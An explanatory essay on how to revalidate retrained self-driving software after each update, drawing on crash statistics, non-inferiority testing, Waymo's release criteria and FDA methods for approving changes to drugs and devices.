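# Revalidating a self-driving system after each update: road evidence and the methods of medical regulation

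## What it means to revalidate a driver that keeps changing

A self-driving vehicle runs on software that uses data from cameras and other sensors to decide how to steer, brake and accelerate. Engineers keep changing this software to fix situations that cars handle badly on the road, and they send each new version to the vehicles over a wireless connection. Nouri, Berger and Törner (2022), in *An Industrial Experience Report about Challenges from Continuous Monitoring, Improvement, and Deployment*, interviewed eight automotive specialists about this way of working and reported that the time between versions ranges from months to, potentially, days.

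Revalidation means showing again, after such a change, that the system is safe enough for its intended use. Long experience on real roads is very persuasive evidence of safety, but it takes so long to gather that the version that produced it may no longer be in use.

### Building and retraining a learned driver

Older self-driving systems work as a chain of separate modules. One locates the car on a map, another recognises objects, another predicts where those objects will go, and a planner, largely written by hand, picks a manoeuvre. In *Reimagining an autonomous vehicle*, Hawke, E and colleagues (2021) at the London company Wayve argued that the hand-written links make this chain brittle, and that a neural network should take over most of it. A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable parameters. In a learned driver, the network receives the sensor data and a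 goal, such as a route, and estimates the motion the car should make. A training program compares the network's output with recorded driving, or scores it in some other way, and adjusts the parameters until the output improves, so nobody writes a rule for passing a cyclist. Conventional control software can still make the car follow the chosen path.

Developers then repeatedly collect driving data, select what to train on, retrain, test the result in simulation and on the road, and freeze one version, called a release, for use on some or all of the fleet.

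In conventional software, an engineer who edits the code for roundabouts can look up which other functions depend on it. There is no such list for retraining, because the system uses the same parameters in every situation. An adjustment that improves the output at roundabouts also changes it everywhere else, by a small or large amount.

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) made an early measurement of this effect in image recognition. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, they counted "negative flips", test images that an old model labels correctly and its replacement gets wrong. They trained two networks of identical design on identical data from different random starting points. Both scored 78.3%, yet they disagreed on 10.4% of the images. If the disagreements split evenly, swapping one network for the other introduces new mistakes on 5.2% of images without changing overall accuracy. Moving from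 an old design to a far more accurate one still produced about 3% negative flips. In one comparison, a training method that rewards agreement with the old model wherever the old model was right cut the rate from 6.44% to 2.35%.

Driving software shows the same churn. In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) retrained two research planners, the part of a driving system that chooses the path, on one group of traffic scenarios after another, and re-tested each new version in 20-second simulations. A planner passed a simulation if the car caused no collision, kept to the drivable area and the right direction, and made reasonable progress. In the main run with one planner, PlanTF, an average update flipped the verdict, from pass to fail or the reverse, on 26% to 29% of scenarios outside the group it had trained on. The overall pass rate for those scenarios fell by only 0.6 to 6 percentage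 points, so a tester watching only that rate would have missed most of the changes. The second planner's driving score fell from 0.823 to 0.318 over the sequence, mostly in a single update, under a method that trains only small added modules. With a variant of that method that also trained on stored examples from earlier groups, the planner finished at 0.828.

Some of this is chance. Two PlanTF trainings that differed only in their random seed disagreed on 4 to 13 of the 56 scenarios. These are also research models in simulation, so the figures could be quite different for a commercial fleet, whose developers presumably guard against such problems. But the mechanism is hard to dismiss. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found it in a driving model built on a general vision-language model, a network trained on images and text from many sources. After further training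 on driving data, the model overlooked curbs and rocks that the original had recognised, and it planned unsafe paths as a result.

### The proposal from Wayve

Hawke and colleagues saw no inherent reason why safety requirements should rule out a learned driver, and gave three arguments for this view. The first is that safety depends on verification and validation and on the design of the whole vehicle system, of which the network is one part. They argued that the established tools should apply "with some thoughtful adaptation". The second is that simpler, interpretable methods can sit around the network as a backup. These methods cannot drive the car in general, but they can catch specific, well-understood failures and stop them from causing harm.

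The third thesis is the one that matters for revalidation: "Scalable safety arguments will use a large non-stationary corpus of empirical evidence." Data are non-stationary when their source changes over time, so that older and newer records do not describe quite the same thing. Hawke and colleagues added that learned driving is not unique in this and gave medicine as a precedent, citing *The Drug Development Process*, a web page of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises drugs and medical devices. They expected that self-driving vehicles might benefit from similar methods to revalidate the learned driver quickly, as part of a wider system, but called this "an open question".

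The whole proposal is a few sentences in a short paper. It does not specify a medical method or include a worked example.

### Software, surroundings and records

Driving evidence can be non-stationary for several reasons, which call for different remedies. The obvious one is that the software changes. Miles driven by last spring's release are direct evidence only about that release, and their relevance to the current one depends on what the retraining changed.

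The surroundings can change too, even if the software doesn't. A company may extend the system's operating domain, meaning the places, roads, weather and hours in which it is allowed to drive, from quiet suburbs to a city centre or from dry days to snow. Traffic also changes. Hawke and colleagues expected driving rules to change as automated cars become common, with shorter following distances as one example. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) treat a thoroughly retrained component and a move to another country as posing the same difficulty. Either can change the failure rate, and a statistical model that assumes a constant rate strictly fits only a finalised version in unchanging conditions.

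Crash rates also depend on which crashes are counted. In the United States in 2013, police and other official reports gave 190 crashes per 100 million miles. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, compares that figure with an estimate of 382, which corrects for unreported crashes. A self-driving fleet with 300 crashes per 100 million miles would look dangerous against the first figure but rather good against the second. The fleet's own count can vary too. Google's test cars had 11 crashes in about 1.3 million autonomous miles between 2009 and 2015, but seven were too mild to require a report to the motor vehicle authority, so a count of reportable crashes would include only four.

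Anyone reading a trend has to distinguish between these. If a company puts out a new release in the same month that it opens service in an easier district and narrows its definition of a crash, its crash rate will probably fall. The company can't tell from the rate alone whether the new release drives any better than the old one.

### The arithmetic of a fixed test

The simplest way to avoid all this would be to freeze one release, drive it under constant conditions, and count deaths until the total supports a conclusion. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far it would have to drive.

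Take a release with a true rate of λ deaths per mile, the same for every mile. Its chance of covering n miles without a death is very nearly e^(−λn). A tester who wants 95% confidence needs a distance so long that a release no safer than human drivers would have at most a 5% chance of getting through it cleanly. Setting e^(−λn) equal to 0.05 and solving gives

n = ln(20) / λ

The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.0. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 per 100 million miles, and dividing 3.0 by that rate gives about 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock write the formula as ln(1 − C) / ln(R), where C is the confidence and R is the probability of completing one mile without a death, which gives the same result for rates this small. Human driving leads to about three deaths over this test distance.

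A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would need about 12.5 years to finish the test. A developer that releases a new version every month would need roughly 15,000 cars driving around the clock, all on one unchanged version, to finish before the next release. Zhao and colleagues noted in 2020 that Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles in total. Its fleet has since driven many times that distance, but across a long series of releases.

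The calculation also optimistically assumes that no deaths occur; a single death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. A release exactly as safe as the average human driver would pass the test with no deaths allowed only one time in twenty, and one twice as safe would still fail about three times in four. A pass shows only that the release is probably no worse than the benchmark, not how safe it is. Kalra and Paddock found that estimating a death rate similar to that of human drivers to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or some 400 years for the same hundred cars.

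Testing for less severe events takes far less driving. At the 2013 rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the same formula gives a requirement of about 3.9 million injury-free miles, which a couple of hundred cars driving non-stop could cover in a month. So the fixed test fails specifically for deaths, which people most want to know about.

### Mileage statistics and the safety case

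In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, used similar calculations to argue against relying on mileage to guarantee safety. They assumed one death per million hours of human driving. At 30 miles per hour, a million hours is 30 million miles, and they judged that a developer would need to drive more than that just to show that its system matches human drivers. (The figure is smaller than RAND's because they assumed a higher human death rate and used a distance with one expected death, where RAND's has three.) They also thought society would demand machines a thousand times safer than people, which raises the distance to 30 billion miles. If an engineer then changes one line of the planning code, the testing "must start all over again", they wrote, because nobody can know whether the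 edit has introduced a new failure.

In their view, simulation did not make the statistical approach workable, because a simulator shown to predict one version's accident rate accurately may fail to predict the next version's. The new version may do something odd that confuses human drivers, and the simulator may have no model of how people react to that.

Their own remedy was Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules that expresses the legal duty of care in mathematics. A car that obeys the rules should never cause an accident, and engineers can use proofs to check that the planning software obeys them. The car must still sense its surroundings correctly, and for that they relied on redundant sensors and on tests against on the order of 100,000 hours of recorded data. Retraining can make sensing worse, as the unseen curbs and rocks suggest, so the formal rules reduce the revalidation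 problem but don't remove it.

There is no real dispute about the arithmetic. Kalra and Paddock also concluded that test-driving alone cannot demonstrate safety in terms of deaths and injuries, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accepted that some meaningful road testing is warranted. People disagree about what road evidence is for. The usual reply to the objection is that road evidence should be only one part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

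Nouri and colleagues describe such an argument as a claim, a body of evidence, and a strategy that connects them. The claim might be that the car yields to pedestrians at crossings. The developer supports it with the design analysis, simulation results, track tests, the record of an independent emergency-braking system, and what happened at real crossings. Zhao and colleagues argue on statistical grounds that fewer road miles can support the same conclusion if the developer has good reason for confidence before the first road mile, for instance because engineers have verified a simple subsystem that brings the car to a safe stop.

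This helps with updates, up to a point. A new release need not invalidate the whole case, since evidence about the brakes or the emergency stop may still hold after the network is retrained, but someone has to show which evidence does. Automotive engineers do this through impact analysis, in which they trace what a change affects and repeat only the relevant work. The specialists whom Nouri, Berger and Törner interviewed found this slow even for ordinary software, because a slight change in the permitted speed range can require a new hazard analysis that takes weeks or months. For retrained networks, they described choosing the tests and monitoring after each change as an enormous challenge. Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research on rapid releases in *The DevSafeOps Dilemma* and reported that, ideally, a minor update should not force a developer to repeat major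 parts of the testing, but that this requires suitable methods.

Zhao and colleagues point out that when the learned core changes, the failures the safety subsystem has to catch also change, even though the subsystem itself is fixed. An emergency brake that dealt well with the old network's mistakes therefore has no track record with the new one's.

### How medicine approves drugs and devices

In the precedent that Wayve pointed to, a product reaches more people only as evidence about it builds up. Researchers first test a candidate drug in the laboratory and on animals. The developer then applies to the FDA for permission to try it on people, and the agency has 30 days to review the application and can halt the trial. FDA's *Step 3*, its guide to clinical research, describes the usual scale of the trials that follow. Phase I looks mainly at dose and acute side effects in 20 to 100 people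 over several months. Phase II enrols up to several hundred patients for as long as two years. Phase III tests whether the drug benefits the people it is meant for, with 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years. Most candidates drop out on the way; only about a third of those in Phase II go on. The FDA long expected two large controlled trials before approval. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026), both senior FDA officials at the time, announced that one such trial plus confirmatory evidence would now normally be enough. *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reported unease among former officials about how the agency had made the change.

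Drugs are still studied after approval because the earlier trials are too small to find rare harms. The formula for the driving test applies here too. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers a particular injury, the true risk could still be about 1 in 1,000, which would mean thousands of injuries once millions of people take it. Further trials (Phase IV) and safety monitoring add evidence over the following years. The compound sold in pharmacies is the same one tested in Phase III, so this evidence accumulates on a fixed product, which the developer of a learned driver does not have.

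Medical devices are a closer comparison. The FDA's approval guide, *Step 3*, sorts them into three classes by risk. Most devices in the lowest class need no application before sale. In the middle class, a maker typically uses the 510(k) route, showing that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. Another route, De Novo, is for new types of device whose technology and safety profile are reasonably well understood. The highest class, which includes implanted defibrillators, goes through premarket approval, where the maker must establish the device's safety and effectiveness independently and may not use data about another device as support. If every release of driving software counted as a new device, the premarket approval rule, applied strictly, would bring back the full restart that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues described. Under 510(k), a maker instead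 compares a product with a predecessor, much as a developer would compare a new release with the one now on the road. For some devices, the FDA will also authorise a predetermined change control plan, which sets out the changes a maker may later make without a new application.

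## Stating what each new version must show

Comparing a new release with the one on the road, as a device maker does under 510(k), requires a claim precise enough to be proved false. The claim must specify which harms count (the outcome), who or what the new release is compared with (the comparator), and how much worse it may be before it fails (the margin). "At least as safe as before" leaves all three open. A testable claim might be that the new release has at most 20% more injury crashes per mile than the current one in the same districts.

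### Outcome, comparator and margin

Developers usually state the goal of beating human drivers in terms of deaths. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), Koopman and Wagner note this and would also count major and minor injuries, and perhaps property damage.

Less severe outcomes are far more frequent, so a tester has more of them to count. According to Waymo's public data page, *Safety Impact*, the company's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Per million miles, they had 0.01 crashes with a serious or fatal injury, 0.29 in which an airbag went off, and 0.67 in which anyone reported an injury. Counting every reported crash would measure harm poorly, because in 41% of those between vehicles or involving a single vehicle, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Counting crashes with any reported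 injury is a fair compromise, but it gives a bruise the same weight as a death, so a release that caused several fewer bruises and one more death would look better.

Once the outcome is fixed, one claim a developer can make is superiority, which means that the new release has a lower crash rate than the comparator. The developer estimates the ratio of the new release's rate to the comparator's, with a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of ratios compatible with the counts. If the whole interval lies below 1, the developer may call the new release safer.

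A non-inferiority claim succeeds if the whole interval lies below 1 plus the margin, so below 1.2 for a margin of 20%. The developer may then say that the new release is not worse by more than the margin, although it may still be somewhat worse. This suits most updates, since engineers typically want to fix one problem without disturbing the rest. (A long chain of such approvals could still hide a gradual decline.)

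Failing to find a difference between two releases does not show non-inferiority. Two releases that have each driven 300,000 miles will almost never differ significantly in injury crashes, because neither is likely to have had one. The confidence interval would be too wide to support a claim of non-inferiority.

An absolute threshold replaces the comparator with a fixed number. RAND's fixed test uses the human death rate as its threshold. Keeping the same threshold from one release to the next is useful, but if a release is far below it, the next can be much worse and still be below it.

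The margin is a judgement about acceptable harm, and drug regulators limit how large it can be. In a typical non-inferiority trial, patients receive either a new drug or an established one, because giving some of them a placebo would be unethical. The FDA expects the margin to be no larger than the established drug's proven advantage over placebo, since otherwise a useless drug could pass. In trials of heart drugs, researchers often choose a margin that requires the new drug to keep at least half of that advantage.

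Human driving could stand in for the placebo, but the rule would then be very loose. Waymo gives a human benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles for its cities, and its fleet's rate is 0.67, an advantage of 3.10. Preserving half of that advantage would let the fleet's rate rise to 2.22, more than three times its present level, which few people would accept from a software update.

Starting from the number of extra injuries may be more sensible. Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week. At five million, a fleet with this crash rate would have about 174 injury crashes a year. A 20% higher rate would add about 35 a year, and a doubled rate would add 174.

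### Average drivers, careful drivers and separate groups

Checking only whether each release beats the average human driver, without comparing it to the previous release, is a weak test of an update when the system is already far ahead of that driver. A new release with 2.01 injury crashes per million miles, three times its predecessor's rate, would still be 47% below Waymo's human benchmark, which the company derives from police records and adjusts for where its cars drive.

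The average also includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. In *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on draft safety principles, Britain's Department for Transport proposed the higher standard of "careful and competent human drivers". British law requires the principles to aim for at least this standard and for an overall improvement in road safety. The department describes careful driving in terms of behaviour such as anticipating hazards, obeying traffic rules and adapting to the weather. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete standard, a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

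The department considered and rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Early British deployments will be too small to give statistically significant results, collision records are unreliable in some areas, and nobody can know a vehicle's collision rate when it is authorised.

International rules use similar words. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted a regulation for driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). It requires them to perform at least as well as a competent human driver (UN News, 2026). A proposed amendment to the accompanying guidance treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*). Manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply the concept, and no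 single approach would be presumed better. Two manufacturers could therefore meet the same standard with quite different claims.

Careful drivers are also hard to use as a statistical comparator, because nobody records how many miles they drive. To assess collision avoidance, Waymo uses a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the conflict, but it says it cannot readily turn this model into a crash rate. The choice of comparator could decide whether a release passes. If careful drivers crashed half as often as the average driver, they would have about 1.9 injury crashes per million miles, and the release with 2.01 would pass against the average driver but fail against the careful one.

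An average can also hide differences between the people at risk. RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, warned the government that aggregate comparisons with human drivers could mask important differences. According to Reed (2021), a group of experts advising the European Commission recommended in 2020 that self-driving vehicles should at least not increase physical harm to their users, or to the other road users they meet, against an appropriate benchmark for each group. The British draft is more permissive because it rules out only a "disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users".

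A fleet can reduce total crashes and still fail these requirements. Over Waymo's mileage, human drivers at the benchmark rate would have had about 1,000 injury crashes, 65 of them with cyclists. A fleet that doubled the cyclist crashes and halved all the others would still cut the total by about 40%. Waymo's fleet had fewer injury crashes than expected with cyclists (9 against 65), pedestrians (7 against 93) and motorcyclists (8 against 43). But these results combine all releases, and the small counts make it very hard to say anything about the latest one.

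### Waymo's release criteria

*In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a multi-company study of how developers test automated driving, found no generally effective way to decide when a system is safe enough. Earlier UN and EU rules also leave room for interpretation. According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025), they define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and take human driving as the baseline, but it remains unclear how developers should handle anything beyond net accident statistics.

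Waymo has described its own approach in unusual detail. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favaro, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out twelve acceptance criteria for approving a release. The criteria are meant to show that deploying the release across the fleet, in the specified places, keeps risk within targets that the company set beforehand.

Several criteria concern how the car drives: collision-avoidance tests, predicted collision risk, impeded progress, compliance with traffic rules, and interactions with vulnerable road users such as pedestrians. Another, the high-severity assessment, covers situations that could cause severe injuries. Reviewers ask how many of the foreseeable situations the testing has covered, how quickly new ones are still appearing, and how the software would probably perform in such situations.

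Other criteria judge whether people have done the necessary work. Under "conservative severity estimates", engineers rate each serious bug by the worst harm it could plausibly cause, and the criterion is met when they have dealt with every bug in scope. Under risk management, any risk that remains above "very low" after mitigation becomes an escalated issue with a deadline. Further criteria cover system safety, cybersecurity, verification and validation, and field safety, which includes monitoring after release and the power to suspend the service.

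In Favaro and colleagues' approach, senior staff weigh the results together rather than combining them into a score. No criterion is sufficient alone and none formally outranks the others, though a single event can block a release and has done so. Senior staff can also approve a release with limits on where and how much it drives. They also see a "hillclimbing" report, which compares frequently measured indicators between releases to check that a change improved what engineers intended.

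Waymo has published the structure of its criteria without the numbers, so outsiders can see what it examines but not how strict it is. For example, the high-severity criterion gives the frequency used to set priorities as "X%".

Waymo says it establishes that a release is safe enough before release, through its criteria and its safety case, and uses the crash record afterwards to check whether that process works. It does not treat the record as proof that a release is safe enough. The record compares Waymo's driving so far with human driving, and a large reduction in crashes does not by itself establish what level of risk is reasonable. The record also pools nearly all the driverless miles, because splitting them by release would leave too little data for firm conclusions. Even the pooled miles are too few for a separate result on deaths.

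This reasoning is sound for software that keeps changing, but it means that the public can inspect the pooled crash record while only the company can see the targets it uses to decide on each release.

### The miles a comparison needs

How much data would a direct comparison take? Suppose the old and new releases are in truth equally safe, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, and drive the same distance under the same conditions. The developer wants an 80% chance of passing the non-inferiority test, known as its power. The developer also accepts a 2.5% chance of passing a release that is worse by exactly the margin. If crashes happen independently, each release needs approximately this many:

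D = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln m)²

Here m is the highest tolerated ratio of the new crash rate to the old. The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 2.5% error rate and the 80% power. The formula includes a factor of 2 because chance affects both releases' counts.

For a margin of 20%, m is 1.2 and its natural logarithm is 0.182, so D is about 470 crashes. Waymo's record over all its releases contains only about 180 injury crashes. Dividing D by 0.67 gives roughly 700 million miles for each release. For a margin that allows a doubling, ln 2 is 0.693, so D falls to about 33 and each release needs 49 million miles.

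At five million miles a week, the whole fleet would take ten weeks to drive 49 million miles and almost three years to drive the 700 million needed for the 20% margin. Ten weeks may be feasible, but the 49-million-mile test is crude. It would pass a new release that had 40 injury crashes when the old one had 33 over the same distance. Treating the old release's crash rate as exactly known would halve the number of crashes needed, but the 20% margin would still require 350 million miles.

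Showing that a release has fewer injury crashes than the average human driver takes far less evidence. A developer could pass a release only if it had at most two injury crashes in two million miles. Human drivers at the benchmark rate would average about 7.5 over that distance and would pass only 2% of the time, while a release with Waymo's rate would pass about 85% of the time. That distance is enough because the two rates differ more than fivefold. It is far too short to show whether the latest update raised the injury crash rate by 20%.

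For rarer outcomes, the distances grow in proportion:

| Outcome | Crashes per million miles | Miles per release, 20% margin | Miles per release, doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 700 million | 49 million |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.6 billion | 113 million |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 0.026 | 18 billion | 1.3 billion |
| Serious or fatal injury | 0.01 | 47 billion | 3.3 billion |

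The serious-injury rate is based on about three crashes, so the last row is a rough estimate. But even if the test only had to rule out a doubling of that rate, a fleet driving five million miles a week would need more than twelve years to test each release. The pedestrian row shows that it is similarly impractical to test a single update statistically against a promise to leave no group worse off.

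### Surrogate outcomes and accelerated approval

Drug developers have a similar problem when a treatment's benefit takes years to appear. They sometimes use a surrogate outcome, something they can measure sooner or more often than the outcome that matters. For instance, blood pressure can stand in for strokes, and tumour shrinkage for longer survival.

Some surrogates have strong enough evidence behind them to support an ordinary approval. The FDA's accelerated approval, introduced in 1992, requires only that the surrogate be reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. It is limited to drugs that treat serious conditions and offer a meaningful advantage over existing treatments. The company must run further trials to confirm the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if they fail. Since a change in the law at the end of 2022, the FDA can require a confirmatory trial to be under way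 before it approves the drug.

Confirmation matters because a plausible surrogate can be badly wrong. Heart-attack survivors with frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors in the 1980s prescribed drugs that suppressed those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, with placebo in patients whose irregular beats the drugs had already suppressed. (Both drugs had come to market before accelerated approval existed.) By 1991, after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, against 26 of the 743 on placebo, so the drugs had more than doubled the death rate even though they improved the surrogate.

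The irregular heartbeats did predict which patients would die, but doctors wrongly assumed that a drug that reduced them would also reduce deaths. Surrogates for driving safety need the same scrutiny, because most of the evidence for them shows only that they predict crashes.

Hard braking is an attractive candidate because it is common. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compared hard-braking events from cars connected to Google's Android Auto with police-reported crashes on about 100,000 stretches of road in California and 65,000 in Virginia. On Californian local roads, drivers braked hard about 0.03 times per mile. A robotaxi fleet that braked hard at that rate would record 470 events in under 16,000 miles, which would take about half an hour at five million miles a week.

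In both states, stretches of road with more hard braking had more crashes, after adjustment for road type, ramps, lanes and bends, but the coefficient was 0.23 in Virginia and only 0.02 in California. If the model uses natural logarithms, stretches with twice as much hard braking had 17% more crashes in Virginia and about 1% more in California. A developer therefore could not use the same rate in both states to convert hard braking into crashes.

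A more basic difficulty is that the braking data came from a recent month and the crash data from several earlier years, so, as the researchers acknowledge, the result reflects stable features such as road layout and local driving habits. It identifies dangerous roads but cannot show that a software update which reduces hard braking on the same roads will reduce crashes. *The Harsh Truth* (2026), which covers 3.4 million harsh braking and acceleration events in Milan, likewise found that they reflect features of the built environment.

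The usefulness of hard braking as a measure also depends on the type of crash. *Measuring Braking Behavior Using Vehicle Tracking and Camera-to-Satellite Homography Rectification* (2026) cites a study of eight junctions with traffic lights, where hard braking more than 400 feet before the stop line was strongly associated with rear-end crashes. That is encouraging for rear-end crashes, which are common, but it is little help in judging whether a car will fail to see a pedestrian. A car that fails in this way may not brake at all, which would make it look safer on this measure.

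Near misses are closer to the harm. Li, Shahane and colleagues cite two conditions that earlier researchers set for using near misses in studies of driver distraction: near misses should have similar causes to crashes, and their frequency should correlate strongly with that of crashes. An update could break the first condition by changing the kinds of mistake the car makes. Koopman and Wagner recommend that engineers investigate each near miss and fix its cause before it leads to a crash. This can be worthwhile even if the number of near misses poorly predicts the number of injuries.

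Simulation allows a developer to count collisions without hurting anyone. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a test that makes dangerous events more frequent and then adjusts the crash count to correct for this. If a manoeuvre by another driver occurs once in 10,000 encounters on real roads and once in 10 in the simulation, each resulting crash counts as one thousandth of a crash. The method gives an unbiased crash rate for the modelled traffic. That rate may not hold for real traffic because, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object, simulated road users may not react to a new release as people would.

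Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with the company's software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the one who had to respond. This is good evidence about crashes that people cause, but the reconstructions cannot include new kinds of crash that the software might cause. Liu and colleagues also cite research in which over 90% of self-driving vehicle crashes occurred without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand, so a test made up of dramatic situations may miss many of the situations that lead to crashes.

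Developers most need to know whether a release that does worse than its predecessor on the surrogate later injures more people, and none of these studies tests that.

Under an equivalent of accelerated approval, a developer could deploy a release based on surrogate evidence but would then have to confirm its safety with injury-crash data. With monthly releases, a fleet driving five million miles a week would have only about 15 injury crashes before the next release, less than half the number needed to rule out even a doubling of the injury-crash rate. The developer could therefore rarely confirm the safety of an individual release in time.

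The developer could instead try to confirm that near misses or simulated collisions are a reliable surrogate for injury crashes. Over dozens of releases, it could compare each change in the surrogate with the change in injury crashes that followed, much as medical researchers compare results across many trials before they trust a surrogate. Waymo says in *Safe to Deploy* (2025) that it uses crash data after deployment to validate its predictions. Its public data page does not list those predictions or separate the crashes by release, so outside researchers cannot yet use it to repeat the check.

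## Sorting changes, agreeing the plan in advance and deciding who approves

A fleet rarely has enough injury crashes to judge one monthly release before the next replaces it, so someone must decide on most releases from test results. If a regulator reviewed each release from scratch, developers would release less often, and fixes for dangerous faults would be delayed too. If developers decide alone, the public has to trust them. For some products, medical regulators take a middle course by sorting changes by risk and, for certain changes, approving the maker's tests in advance and then letting the maker run them.

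### The FDA's change control plan

The FDA proposed the predetermined change control plan in a 2019 discussion paper, and Congress put it into law in 2022, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. The FDA's current guidance for devices that use AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, dates from August 2025. A maker submits the plan with its 510(k), De Novo or premarket approval application. Once the FDA has authorised the device and the plan, the maker can carry out the planned changes without a new application for each. The guidance sets out what the agency expects to see but, as the law firm Knobbe Martens notes, is not legally enforceable.

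A plan has three parts. Baumhardt (2025) goes through them in detail in *Small Change*, using a December 2024 issue of the guidance that has the same structure.

The description of modifications lists the changes the maker plans. The FDA recommends a limited number, each specific enough for the maker to test. The maker also states when each change will happen, whether it will be made automatically or by hand, and how many of the devices already in use will receive it. Ropes & Gray adds that for automatic updates, the maker should say how often to expect them and set "guardrails" that define how far each one may go.

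The modification protocol explains how the maker will develop, test and install the changes. It covers the data, including test data that are independent of the training data and come from several sites representing the patients. It gives the purpose of retraining and the events that trigger it. It sets the performance tests and their pass marks, both for each change alone and for all the changes together. It also describes how the maker will inform users about the update and watch for problems afterwards.

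In the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of the changes. It compares the device with each change to the device without any, considers whether one change affects another, and describes the cumulative effect of making them all.

A plan generally cannot change what the device is for. The FDA allows some adjustments to the stated conditions of use, such as naming another compatible device, and decides case by case. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the August guidance includes a flowchart for deciding whether a change still needs a new application. If the change does need one, the maker must also summarise what it has already changed under the plan, so that the agency knows the device's current state. Changing the plan also requires authorisation. A maker that departs from its plan without permission may be selling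 an illegal device, which the FDA can act to seize.

The protocol should state that if a change misses its pass mark and the maker cannot resolve the failure, the maker will record the failure and will not implement the change. The maker may fix the problem and test again, or repeat the test if it finds that the failure had a cause unrelated to the plan, such as a corrupted test file. The FDA doesn't review each change, so the maker normally makes this judgement itself.

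As some protection against abuse, the FDA may withhold clearance of a plan in a 510(k) application if the company has a record of breaking quality rules. It also recommends that a device's public summary include the planned changes, the tests and the performance requirements, as appropriate. Waymo's published release criteria would fall short of this recommendation because they give "X%" in place of a number.

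An early example is Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised through De Novo in February 2020 with a plan for future modifications. The software helps people without specialist training take ultrasound pictures of the heart by giving instructions on how to move the probe. A retrained version could give worse instructions, but the maker can test most of what matters because the user is always trying to obtain one of a small set of standard views, and experts can grade whether a picture is good enough for diagnosis. A cardiologist also looks at the pictures before treating anyone and may catch problems that the tests miss.

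### Manufacturing changes and new influenza strains

Drug regulators were approving changes without repeating the original trials long before medical AI. Many modern drugs, called biologics, contain proteins made by living cells, and a move to a larger factory or a new purification step can slightly alter the protein. Under a 2004 international guideline, Q5E, the maker does a comparability study, comparing the protein's structure, purity, stability and biological activity before and after the change. The two versions must be highly similar, though not necessarily identical, and existing knowledge must be good enough to predict that any differences will not harm patients. If doubt remains, the maker does further studies, in people if necessary.

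US rules sort these changes by their potential to cause harm. A change with substantial potential for harm needs FDA approval before the maker distributes the product. For a moderate one, the maker usually notifies the agency 30 days before distribution, and it reports minor changes once a year. The maker can also ask the FDA to approve a comparability protocol, a set of tests for a future change, and then use a lighter reporting route when it makes the change. The device plan applies much the same idea to software.

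Comparability studies are defensible because scientists know a great deal, though not everything, about which measurable properties of a protein affect patients. In 1998 the maker of Eprex, a hormone treatment for anaemia, replaced one of its stabilising ingredients. Over the next few years well over a hundred patients developed antibodies against both the drug and their own natural hormone, and almost stopped making red blood cells. Researchers suspected substances from the syringes' rubber stoppers, or clumps of protein, but never fully settled the cause. The laboratory comparison had not predicted the reaction, which usually took months of treatment to appear.

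Influenza vaccines change even more regularly. Twice a year the World Health Organization recommends strains for the coming season, and manufacturers update their vaccines to match. American regulators have long accepted a new strain as a supplement to the existing licence, without a new efficacy trial. The European Union used to require a small trial of each year's vaccine but dropped that requirement about a decade ago.

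When a manufacturer updates the influenza vaccine, it keeps the manufacturing process, dose and vaccine type the same and replaces a known component whose role in immunity researchers have studied for decades. This knowledge helps predict the updated vaccine's safety better than its effectiveness. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that the vaccine prevented 60% of medically treated influenza in the 2010–11 season but only 19% in 2014–15, when the main circulating virus had drifted away from the vaccine strain.

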